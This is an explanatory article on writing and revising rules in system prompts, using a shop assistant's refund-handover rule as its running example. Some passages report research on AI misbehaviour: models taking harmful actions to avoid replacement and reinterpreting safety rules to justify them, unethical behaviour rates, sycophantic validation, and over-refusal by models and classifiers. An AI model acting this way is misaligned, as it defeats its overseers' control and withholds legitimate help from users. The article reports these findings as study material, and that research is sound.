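The Fable 5.1 rule on song lyrics, which Willison quotes, does all of this. It forbids reproducing lyrics "in whole or in part", and names the last lines, a chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a person pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Once the model has declined, it should keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" for the rest of the conversation. That phrase covers rewordings as a class, since nobody could list them all. The model should also judge whether a work is old enough to quote by what it knows of the date, whatever the user claims,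 and decline if unsure.

A scope statement can also mark where a rule stops applying. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* addresses that model's tendency to fix nearby code and add test files without being asked. The suggested instruction tells the model to report such extras instead of doing them, but specifies that this is "about extras only" and that the model must still implement everything the task requires. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that unrequested additions dropped substantially with no measurable change in task success.

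The shop's scope sentence alone doesn't make the rule cover the double charge. It helps when a customer asks for a partial refund in the tenth message, but a model that treats the three nouns as a complete list will apply that list to every message, so the developer also needs to state the category.

### Defining the trigger by its effect

After lyrics, the Fable 5.1 prompt covers pictures. It forbids drawing a known character and tells the model to consider what the finished picture "would add up to", regardless of which names the request includes or omits. If the details in the request clearly identify a character, the model should treat the request as if it named that character. The prompt also rules out "alternative" elements that still combine into the same recognisable image.

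The prompt illustrates this with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a blue hedgehog running very fast. The request never mentions the video game character Sonic. In the model answer, Claude says that this is Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl with a comet's tail. A note explains that the answer is right because Claude recognises the character from the description alone, declines in one sentence, and provides an unrelated original design.

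Willison sent the same request to Fable 5.1 and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. Because the request came straight from the prompt, this shows only that the model can reproduce an example it has just read. A better test would describe a different character without naming it and include near misses, such as an ordinary brown hedgehog in a garden.

Other published rules use the same method. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes a sample rule that the model should check with the user before "irreversible or destructive actions", whichever command would cause them. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 bases a search rule on what the model knows. The model should search before answering if a question centres on a name it doesn't confidently recognise, or one from a fast-moving field. The guide explains that partial knowledge makes an out-of-date answer sound authoritative, so familiarity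 is no reason to skip the search.

For the shop, an effect-based trigger classifies several of the hard messages correctly. Correcting a double charge and honouring a discount code that failed at the checkout both mean returning money, while fixing a typo on the refund page and answering a customer whose second charge has already disappeared do not.

The method requires predicting the outcome of a request, though, and some messages don't give enough information to do that. "My parcel never came" could end in a refund or a second parcel. The developer has to decide such cases or tell the assistant to ask which the customer would prefer. The wording of an effect can also leave out a case that the old list included. "Returning money" alone doesn't cover a customer who cancels a subscription before the next bill, so the version in the table says "returning or stopping a payment".

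All four methods fit into one short rule:

"Only staff can return or stop a payment. If giving the customer what they want would mean returning or stopping all or part of a payment, pass the conversation to a human. Refunds, chargebacks and cancellations are examples. Do this at any point in the conversation, even if the customer also asks about something else. Answer general questions about refunds yourself."

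The restated rule is about 60 words long, more than three times the length of the original, but it doesn't need a new clause each time a customer is overcharged in a new way.

### What the companies measured

The prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to tell the model to write no comments by default and never to write a comment longer than one short line. Anthropic says this rule was wrong for some requests, because users have their own preferences and very complex code may need a long explanation. It kept the rule anyway because older models wrote many incorrect comments without it. The new prompt tells the model to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and to match its comment density, naming and idiom.

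This change was part of the cut that removed over 80% of the prompt for newer models with no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations. Anthropic also moved instructions on code review and verification into skills that the model opens when it needs them, and deleted instructions that repeated the tool descriptions. The evaluations tested these changes together, so they didn't compare specific rules with general ones, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the comments improved. The new rule also needs surrounding code to match, which an empty project doesn't have.

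Anthropic's guide claims more directly that a short instruction to be brief works as well for Fable 5 as listing each pattern to avoid. Without such instructions, the model may survey options it won't pursue, explain root causes at length, write heavily structured summaries of code changes, and add comments that narrate the next line. The guide gives no scores and doesn't describe the test. Its sample instruction isn't purely general, since it names sentence fragments, abbreviations, chains of arrows and jargon as the wrong ways to save space.

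Brevity is also an easy case, because all four patterns are obviously ways of writing too much and the instruction applies to every reply. The shop's rule is harder to follow because the model has to notice, in the middle of another task, what a failed discount code and a bank dispute have in common.

When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 prompt, it made one rule more general and another more specific. The Fable 5 version recommended one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suspects that the model had followed the numbers too literally. The same revision made the list of financial details much longer. A capable model can judge how many searches a question needs, but it has to be told Anthropic's policy on storing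 someone's rent.

The most general instruction leaves the decision to the model. Willison (2026) passes on a tip to tell Fable to use its own judgement about when to write tests, rather than to write them only for larger features. That can work where the model's habits already match what the developer wants. But "Use your judgement about when to hand over" would give the shop's assistant no information about who is allowed to issue refunds.

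### Comparisons in prompted models

Controlled comparisons support specific rules more strongly than the companies' recent advice does. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tested a prompted tool that helps engineers find hazards in a design. The paper reports that adding 21 principles written for the tool raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. With a list of generic principles for Claude instead, the tool scored 1.05, about the same as with no principles. Adding the generic list to the specific one made no measurable difference.

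However, the two lists differed in subject as well as generality. The specific principles concerned hazard analysis, and the generic ones mostly didn't. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt should address the task at hand, but not that 21 specific principles beat one well-chosen general principle about hazard analysis.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested rules of different lengths in prompts for models that judged whether instructions to a robot were acceptable. Without rules, the base model matched the desired answer 83.6% of the time in normal conditions and did much worse when the researchers set it up to act as an adversary. Longer and more specific rules tended to help in the adversarial setup, though the researchers describe the correlation as loose. They suggest that a very general rule leaves too much to the model's own standards,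 which is a problem if those standards are bad. Judging whether an instruction violates a long, specific set of rules depends less on those standards. But long rules are hard for people to check, and they slow the model down when the prompt includes them in full.

General rules about manner can fail completely. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a GPT-4o chatbot that helped people reflect on their lives. Rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, changed its behaviour. The researchers also told it not to be overly agreeable, but it still validated the user in 51.7% of its turns. An instruction to challenge the user, present in one prompt and absent from another, made no difference. GPT-4o is an old model known for agreeableness, so a current one might respond better, but a developer can't assume that a broad description of good behaviour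 will have any effect.

Okamoto and colleagues varied how firmly a prompt stated the same regulation. When the prompt mentioned no fine, replacing the command with a neutral statement that the state had "enacted an environmental regulation" lowered compliance from 100% to 60% for Grok 4.1 Fast, from 100% to 32% for Gemma and from 83% to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B fell only to 96%, and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. The neutral statement also omits the requirement to use certified vendors, so some models may have lacked the information needed to comply. A rule rewritten around its purpose should therefore still state the action as an explicit instruction. "Our staff look after people with payment problems", for example, describes the shop's arrangement but doesn't instruct the assistant to do anything.

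The same researchers tested a general instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request" while employees pressed the assistant to break the rule. The instruction raised compliance by an average of 76 percentage points for Grok and 7 for GLM across nine kinds of pressure. These results reflect obedience more than coverage, because the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the cases where they broke it.

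None of these experiments compares how the same rule performs on unnamed cases and near misses when it is written as a list, as a category and with its reason. The shop's developer can run this comparison with the test set from the previous section. This would take a few hundred short conversations for each version of the rule.

### What training research adds

Researchers have studied general and specific principles for longer in training than in prompts. In *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices become the data for training another model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote four principles against each of five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and compared training on these with training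 on a general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

The general principle did slightly worse on the listed traits, which it never named. It did better than a standard model trained on human feedback at detecting ordinary harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with the principle almost as harmless as one whose principles targeted harm explicitly. Only large models generalised this well. The researchers concluded that detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms, and warned that a short principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues from legal theory that a vague principle applies widely but unpredictably.

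Smaller, specialised models seem to need more detail. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025) compares versions of a mental health chatbot trained with no principles, vague principles and specific principles. They scored 13.74, 18.29 and 24.08 respectively on a set of five guidelines. Replacing two of the four specific principles with vague versions lowered the score to 19.45, removing about four fifths of the advantage over the vague set.

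A later paper, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of explaining rules from the effect of adding detail. The researchers trained models on documents about a set of rules before showing them examples of good behaviour. One version of the rules contained only five core rules, a second also explained the values behind each of the five, and a third divided each of them into many subrules. The second and third versions were matched for length. The researchers then put the models in situations where they could avoid being replaced by taking harmful actions.

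Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

A simpler experiment by the same team shows that the reason a model learns for its preferences affects how it generalises them. The team trained two models on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Earlier training documents had explained these preferences to one model as a liking for affordable things and to the other as a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.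 The cheese examples fit either value, much as the shop's three nouns fit several categories.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on examples of correct behaviour was less effective when the examples didn't include reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to do something unethical lowered the model's rate of unethical behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

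Training changes the model itself, whereas a reason in a prompt is one sentence among many that the model may or may not use. These studies make it plausible that reasons help a prompted model extend a rule to new cases, but they don't show how much reasons help.

### The cost of applying a rule too widely

Every rewrite that widens a rule risks sending the wrong customers to staff. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many customers it affects and what each mistake costs:

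net benefit = (extra correct handovers × cost of a miss) − (extra needless handovers × cost of a needless one)

Adding "If in doubt, hand over" to the shop's original rule brought 25 more correct handovers a day and 162 more needless ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed handover is more than about 6.5 times (162 / 25) as bad as a needless one. If naming the category instead brought the same 25 correct handovers but only 18 more needless ones, it would be worthwhile as long as a missed handover was at least 0.72 times as bad. For a rule about suicide and self-harm, a miss is so much worse than a needless handover that even 162 needless handovers for 25 correct ones might be acceptable.

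Forceful wording tends to make models apply a rule too broadly. Anthropic warns, for example, that "CRITICAL: You MUST" makes some models use tools too often. Explaining the reason for a rule gives the model something to check a case against. Mintlify's *Best Practices for Skill Development* quotes Anthropic's skill-writing tool, which recommends explaining "why things are important in lieu of heavy-handed musty MUSTs".

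OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 advises reserving "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for true invariants and gives an example of a decision rule for a judgement call. The example lets the model search again if a required fact is missing or the user asked for a comprehensive list, but not merely to improve the phrasing. The rule lists near misses as well as the cases that justify another search. OpenAI's newer guide for GPT-6.2 doesn't repeat the advice, and one of its samples uses "only" in a rule about when to stop and ask the user, which is a judgement call.

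A rule can also start to apply too broadly when the model changes. Many prompts contain lines against bullets and bold text because earlier Claude models overused both. Fable 5.1 uses less formatting by default, so Anthropic warns that these lines can now suppress useful structure. It advises developers to delete them or to say when formatting is appropriate.

Needless refusal is the most studied form of over-application. *C3AI* (2025) trained one version of a small Llama model on 58 written principles and another on 15. On a test of exaggerated refusal, where lower is better, both versions and the baseline without this training scored between 0.39 and 0.56. Current models are far stronger, but the problem persists in the separate classifiers that screen requests to them. Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but gives no rates.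 It advises users to ask "Are there any bugs in this program?" rather than whether the program compiles without errors, which is more likely to set off a false alarm.

The lyrics rule is designed to allow some needless refusals. A songwriter who pastes in their own verses line by line may get no help with them, because the rule lists that situation as a way of extracting someone else's song. The instruction to keep declining reworded requests then makes a mistaken first refusal last for the whole conversation. A company facing lawsuits from music publishers may find this acceptable, but the shop has no comparable reason to let one wrong decision bind the assistant for the rest of a chat.

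### When a closed list is better

A closed list works better when the author can name every case, as with the three invoice fields in the accounts department's spreadsheet. It also suits boundaries that nobody could infer from a principle. A model couldn't infer from any statement of purpose that it may store someone's rent but not their salary, so Anthropic had to write both down.

Permissions need closed lists more often than precautions do. Suppose the shop lets its assistant give store credit of up to ten dollars for a late parcel or a missing item. If the model extends that list to "similar inconveniences", the shop loses money and customers learn what to say to get credit. If it reads the list strictly, the worst result is an unnecessary handover to staff. The developer should therefore write "in these two cases and no others". With a rule about when to hand over, reading it too narrowly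 is the worse mistake, so the same prompt can contain a broad rule about when to involve staff and a narrow one about what the assistant may give away.

Exact wording also matters when a small departure would do damage. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends precise instructions for database changes that must run in a fixed order, and general direction for code reviews, where the best approach depends on the context. It adds that a skill that works for Opus may need more detail for Haiku, a smaller model. A developer who moves the shop's assistant to a cheaper model may therefore need to restore some named cases to the prompt.

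Even the strictest list of rules in a prompt can't force a model to comply. Anthropic publishes instructions for agents that handle money and tells developers to copy them word for word. The instructions forbid the model to send any payment itself, even when a person says they have approved it. Anthropic says these instructions guide Claude but don't enforce anything. If an agent must never send payments, the company recommends giving it a tool that can request them and no tool that can send them.

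## Examples, checking steps and reminders

A developer can't always rewrite a rule. For example, a lawyer may have approved the exact wording of the refund rule. The developer can still put worked examples next to the rule, tell the model to check each case against it before answering, or repeat it just before the model replies.

### What an example can rule out

A worked example pairs a customer's message with the right action. A model might infer any of several rules from the shop's three nouns, and an example helps if it eliminates some of those rules. The table compares five examples with four of the possible rules.

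| Example | Right action | "The message uses a listed noun" | "The customer is backing out of a purchase" | "The request would cost the shop money" | "The customer wants a payment undone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want a refund" | Hand over | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| "Can I get a refund for these boots?" | Hand over | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| "You billed me twice" | Hand over | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
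| "Could I have 10% off?" | Answer | Fits | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| "Your refund page has a typo" | Answer | Ruled out | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The two refund requests don't eliminate any of the possible rules, and twenty more wouldn't either. The double charge and the discount request together eliminate all but the one the developer meant.

Patrick Winston made near misses a standard idea in machine learning in 1970. His program learned what an arch is from arrangements of blocks. One near miss, an arrangement whose uprights touched, taught it that an arch needs a gap between them. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during one phase of training, each extra negative example could improve a language model's accuracy ten times as much as each extra positive one. That advantage may not carry over to examples in prompts.

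*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compared ambiguous and unambiguous examples in prompts. In one task, the model saw companies paired with people and had to name the right person for a new company. Some pairs fitted several relations, such as when a company's founder also runs it, while others pointed to only one. The unambiguous examples gave higher accuracy, and their advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

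### Similar and varied examples

Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing examples from a large pool for each new query. One method took the examples most similar to the query. Another picked them one at a time by this score, which also rewards variety:

score = α × similarity to the query + (1 − α) × difference from the examples already chosen

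In the main tests, α was 0.5. With four examples, Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.1% of film reviews correctly using the most similar examples, 92.8% using the mixed score and 91.3% using random ones. When it turned geography questions into database queries, it scored 62.8% with the most similar examples, 71.1% with the mixed score and 12.5% with random ones. Variety helped with the harder task, but only among examples that were still relevant.

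The mixed score also did better than similarity alone when the examples came from a different source than the query, such as shopping reviews for a query about a film. Of these results, this is the closest to an unnamed case. Variety is also useful in a system prompt because the examples usually stay the same for every customer and can't all resemble the next message.

Negative examples don't guarantee that a model will learn where a category ends. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) asked models to spot light-verb constructions, phrases such as "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The prompt gave a positive and a negative example for each of several verbs. This mostly stopped the tendency to answer "no" to everything, and Llama 3.1 8B then recognised 87.8% of the constructions. But it also wrongly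 applied the label to 39% of the phrases in one negative group and 49% in the other. GPT-OSS-20B recognised a similar share of the constructions, 85.7%, and wrongly labelled 25% and 8% of the phrases in the same two groups.

Carelessly chosen examples may not help. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), three examples mostly didn't help Llama models sort arguments, except for the smallest model. *EdgeLM* (2026), a method for questions about tables, deliberately selects similar cases with different answers. It also adds cases that the model got wrong without examples, showing the wrong answer beside the correct one. The shop's developer could do the same with a double charge that the assistant failed to hand over.

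Examples can also outweigh the text around them. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples that followed a false rule about physics, history or another subject. The prompt hinted, for example, that the rule was somebody's personal theory, then asked a question that called for the true answer. Among answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's were true 55% of the time, and those of five other recent models were true between 14% and 45% of the time.

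In tests on Qwen3 models without instruction training, removing the examples raised this score by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing the statement of the false rule raised it by only 7.5. Larger models were better at picking up patterns from examples, but no better at seeing that a pattern didn't apply. Some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable, since a person who supplies several worked answers in one style often wants another in the same style. Even so, if a developer writes "any payment" and then gives only refunds as examples, the model may follow the examples.

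These studies don't show how examples affect the way a model applies a rule to cases that neither the rule nor the examples mention. To test this, the shop's developer could keep the rule fixed, try one set of similar examples and one set of varied examples with near misses, and compare the handovers on held-out cases that appear in neither set.

### Anthropic's conflicting advice on examples

Anthropic's general prompting guide calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer Claude's format, tone and structure. It recommends a few examples that closely match the real use, cover edge cases and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern.

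In a July 2026 article, Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, included giving Claude examples in a list of practices that no longer suit newer models. Giving examples of how to use a tool was once "the number one rule", but Shihipar writes that they limit the newest models to part of what they might otherwise try. He recommends designing the tool so that its options make clear how to use it. In a to-do list tool, for instance, the permitted statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" suggest how to use it.

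The guide covers models released since that article, so it isn't simply out of date. The two pieces of advice may describe the same effect in different situations. A developer may want the model confined to one reply format, whereas an agent with a hard programming task may need to use a tool in a way nobody has demonstrated. Neither page gives measurements. Anthropic still uses worked examples in its own prompts, such as the hedgehog example in the Fable 5.1 system prompt.

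The refund rule combines both situations. Every customer it covers goes to a human, but customers can describe their problems in many ways. Its examples should therefore all show the same kind of handover, while varying the customers' messages as much as possible.

### Checking the case before answering

A checking step makes the model decide whether a rule applies before it writes its reply. The shop's prompt might include this instruction: "Before you reply, work out why the refund rule exists, what this customer wants, and whether the rule is meant for this case." The model then answers a direct question instead of having to notice the rule unprompted, which was harder in the taxi-and-cello conversations.

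Much of the research on such steps concerns rules that are worded too broadly. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models ten situations that might call for an exception, each at six levels of severity. In one, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. Among the people, 72.7% would accept the return. In another, a friend has asked for flour for a birthday cake at no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01, and 92.3% of people would buy it.

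The models usually refused both. People also became more flexible as the violation got smaller. For example, 90.6% of people refused to deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 59.6% agreed when the address was 0.01 miles outside it. Most models refused almost regardless of the distance. Google's models were the most flexible, but even they were stricter than people in most of the 60 combinations of situation and severity.

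When GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step about the policy and the exception, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's narrowed only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Telling models to use an ethical theory didn't help much either. When asked to apply virtue ethics, GPT-4o decided that a trustworthy friend would not spend the extra cent. Evidently, a model can use its reasoning to defend a literal reading as easily as to question it. Training on people's explanations worked better, cutting GPT-4o's gap from 42.6 to 15.9 points, but few developers can retrain a model for each rule.

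Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar benefit from a prompt. It has four steps:

1. Separate the user's underlying goal from the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, for reasons such as safety or law, or as a soft guideline that can bend.
3. If the goal and the rule conflict, compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision.

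Khan tested GPT-4o on 20 scenarios. It made the desired decision in 95% of them when given the four steps, 80% with no special prompt and 75% with "Let's think step by step". In one scenario, a new employee's laptop cost $1,501.50 and the budget was $1,500. GPT-4o bought the laptop when it followed the four steps, but refused to in the other two conditions.

The evidence for the method is weak. The difference between 95% and 80% is three scenarios, which could easily be chance, and Khan set the desired answers. The prompt also describes a soft guideline as "a preference, budget, or heuristic" that can bend, so it nearly states the answer about the laptop. In the one scenario counted as a failure, GPT-4o refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had set "yes" as the desired answer but considers the refusal sound.

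Both studies also test whether a model can loosen a rule, but the case of the customer who was billed twice requires the model to extend one. A prompt about when rules may bend could lead the assistant to hand over fewer customers. The shop's checking step should therefore have the assistant check whether a message falls under the rule's purpose but not its wording, or the reverse.

### A check on every rule

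In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) tested a setup much closer to the shop's problem. Their company makes Parlant, software for customer service agents that follow rules of the form "When X, then Y". Before the agent replies, a separate step decides which rules apply. In the structured version, the model fills in a form for each rule. It copies out the condition, explains whether the conversation meets it, notes whether the agent has already taken the action, and gives the rule a score from 1 to 10. Rules that score 6 or above take effect.

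Copying the condition puts the rule's text next to the judgement. The question about earlier actions is useful because some rules apply once and others continuously. For example, an agent should offer a pizza discount once per order, but a rule never to recommend pineapple holds throughout.

The researchers ran GPT-4o five times on each of 22 scenarios about choosing rules. A run counted as correct only if the model picked exactly the right set of rules. The success rate was 70.4% without reasoning, 80.9% with free reasoning and 84.2% with the form. The 3.3-point gap between the form and free reasoning is equivalent to less than one scenario, so the test mainly suggests that some kind of checking helps. The researchers tested their own product on their own scenarios. The form covers only each rule's condition, not its purpose.

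### When writing out the rules does harm

A check can also make a model worse. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied conversations in which users add, change and withdraw formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on 240 of these conversations, with and without a system prompt telling the model to write out the current rules before each answer.

| Measure | Answering directly | Writing out the rules first |
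|---|---|---|
| Share of current rules followed | 79% | 59% |
| Share of withdrawn rules still followed | 11% | 16% |
| Conversations with no error of either kind | 28% | 9% |

Only 0.3% of the lists the model wrote were correct. It left rules out, confused one type with another, mistook task details for rules, and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn. Once a wrong list is in the text, the model may follow it instead of what the user said.

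Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and it had to reconstruct a changing set of rules over up to eight turns. Judging one message against one rule is easier, particularly if the prompt supplies the rule's text, as Parlant's form does. The developer can still watch for the same failure by reading a sample of the written checks. If the assistant writes "the rule covers only refunds, chargebacks and cancellations" before each reply, the check is reinforcing the literal reading.

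Checking the rules correctly doesn't guarantee that a model acts correctly either. After training, the same model wrote out the rules correctly in 92% of turns in familiar conversations, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. Further training that contrasted good and bad replies fixed this.

Long reasoning can also make a model follow its instructions less closely. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured models' attention to the constraints in a prompt. While the model wrote its answer, this attention was generally lower in cases where step-by-step reasoning made compliance worse, and it often rose where reasoning helped. The measurements don't prove that attention caused the difference, but they suggest keeping a check short and putting its verdict right before the reply.

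### Repeating a rule just before the answer

A reminder repeats an instruction, or points back to it, close to where the model starts its answer. The best-known test, *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026), added a second task to each of 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 types of formatting requirement. Programs checked whether o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B still met the requirement. A second version of each prompt stated the requirement under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended by telling the model to remember it. The table shows compliance without these changes, then with them.

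| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 92.2% | 87.8% → 92.2% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% → 94.8% | 77.4% → 92.2% | 86.2% → 93.3% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 91.5% | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% → 95.6% | 84.4% → 100% | 84.4% → 100% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
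| Summary of a news article | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

Every added task lowered compliance, and adding five maths problems lowered it most, by 17 to 20 percentage points. Adding one maths problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points, though there were only six prompts of each type. Handing over a customer, like writing a closing phrase, is a single action to be taken later, so the refund rule may be similarly easy to miss.

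The reminder explains only part of the recovery, which looks almost complete. Mittal acknowledges changing several things at once without testing them separately. The second version also dropped the original writing task, such as an essay, and kept only its formatting requirement. With one maths problem, the average answer shrank from 624 tokens to 317. The models therefore had less to do, which may be why they often did better than with no added task.

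Another of Mittal's experiments tests the reminder alone by comparing prompts with and without it. The prompts had one to five requirements and up to three maths problems. On average, the reminder raised the share of answers that met every requirement by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each combination used only ten prompts. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each requirement, because one general sentence can't keep them all prominent.

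Varshney and Yadav tested more specific reminders. Software kept an accurate list of the current rules and gave it to the untrained Llama-3.1-8B at every turn. The model then followed 88% of the rules, up from 80%, and 39% of conversations had no errors, up from 29%. When the reminder also listed withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed 38% of those withdrawn rules, compared with 13% without a reminder. Reminders should therefore leave out rules that no longer apply.

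Newer models may need fewer reminders. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions or gave more weight to those near the end of the prompt, and that it has since deleted the repetition from Claude Code. But for very long conversations, it still suggests placing reminders in the user's turn. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also recommends resending one instruction, about making several tool calls at once, after every round of results.

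A reminder brings a rule back to the model's attention without changing what the rule covers. For Mittal's models, the formatting requirement clearly applied to the answer. It is less clear that the shop's rule covers a double charge, and repeating "refund, chargeback or cancellation" just before the assistant replies doesn't make it clearer. The repetition may even make the three nouns look more like a complete list. If the assistant also misses "I want a refund" late in a long chat, a reminder may well help. If it misses only the double charge, the reminder would have to state the rule's purpose, because the purpose is what would extend the rule to that case.

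### Tokens and delay

Examples and reminders lengthen the prompt, while a checking step lengthens the model's output. A model reads its prompt largely in parallel but writes one token at a time, so a checking step adds far more delay. Providers also usually charge several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

The table shows the estimated extra tokens and time that each addition requires for one reply from the shop's assistant. The estimates assume six examples of 25 tokens each, a reminder of 30 tokens and a writing speed of 60 tokens a second. The figures for checking are the increases that Karov and colleagues measured when their system chose which rules applied.

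| Addition | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples | 150 | 0 | Very little |
| Reminder | 30 | 0 | Very little |
| Check with a form | Length of the form | 241 | About 4 seconds |
| Check with free reasoning | Length of the instruction | 357 | About 6 seconds |

The form used fewer tokens than free reasoning here because deciding whether a rule applies needs only short answers. But Parlant also uses forms to choose tools and write the reply. Across all three steps, forms raised the average output from 170 tokens to 1,435, while free reasoning raised it to 915.

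Many current models already reason before they reply, so a separate written check may duplicate work. Anthropic says a general instruction to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a handwritten plan. It also says some of its models may decline to write out their reasoning in the reply. It recommends asking most Claude models to verify their answers before finishing. But Opus 5 checks its work without being told, so Anthropic advises developers to delete such instructions for that model because they add tokens and delay.

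## Revising a rule from its failures

When the assistant answers a double-charged customer instead of handing them over, the developer knows something needs fixing but can't tell from one failed message how much of the rule to change.

### Adding the case that failed

Most developers change a prompt as little as they can. According to Yang and colleagues, they start with a short prompt, notice an answer they dislike and add an instruction to prevent it. This shows them only a small part of the model's behaviour. They are especially likely to miss conditional requirements, which made up 40% of the requirements the researchers compiled but only 14.3% of those they took from published prompts.

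Suppose the shop's developer finds twelve missed messages in a month: six about double charges, four about failed discount codes and two about trials that became subscriptions. The developer adds all three cases to the rule and reruns the twelve messages, and the assistant hands over every one. That result shows very little, because the developer wrote the new text to fit those messages.

Some of the failed messages might have passed on a rerun without any change to the rule. If the assistant handles a certain kind of message correctly half the time, and the developer collects 40 such messages that each failed once, about 20 will pass on the next run under the old rule. The developer should therefore rerun the messages under both the old rule and the new one.

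Fitting a rule too closely to the examples at hand is a form of *overfitting*. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, illustrate it with a prompt for counting objects. A broad rule tells the model to list every item before giving the total. A narrow one tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables. They describe a prompt's inefficiency as:

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

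A rule's scope is how relevant it is across all the inputs the prompt should handle, on a scale from 0 to 1. A long prompt can still be efficient by this measure if its rules apply widely. Scope is hard to measure, so the researchers use the formula as a guide and have a model judge whether each edit makes the prompt narrower.

Like people, programs that revise prompts automatically can add rules that fit the examples they have seen but don't help with new ones. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), one such program added specific tips for competition mathematics. Accuracy on the practice problems rose from 60% to 66.7%, but accuracy on separate problems was 50.2%, slightly lower than the original prompt's 51.1%. In *SAGE* (2026), a prompt for a financial labelling task grew to about 12,000 tokens as a model kept adding rules for telling labels apart, and the prompt then did poorly on test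 data. The model had instructions to keep all existing rules intact, which may explain some of the growth.

### Holding out whole kinds of case

A sounder way to revise a rule has five steps:

1. Collect the failures, including needless handovers as well as misses.
2. Group them by the reason the assistant got them wrong.
3. Write down what each group has in common.
4. Rewrite the trigger to match, and delete any named cases that the new wording makes unnecessary.
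5. Test the result on kinds of case that nobody looked at while writing it.

Failures should be grouped by the mechanism behind them rather than by wording or topic, as the optimiser in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) does. It also requires each group's description to let a model invent further failures of that type without seeing the original. The shop's twelve messages cover three topics, but in nine of them the customer might report a payment problem without asking for anything. In the other three, the customer might report a payment problem and ask about delivery, and the assistant might answer only the delivery question. A new trigger could help with the nine, while the three may need a reminder or a checking step.

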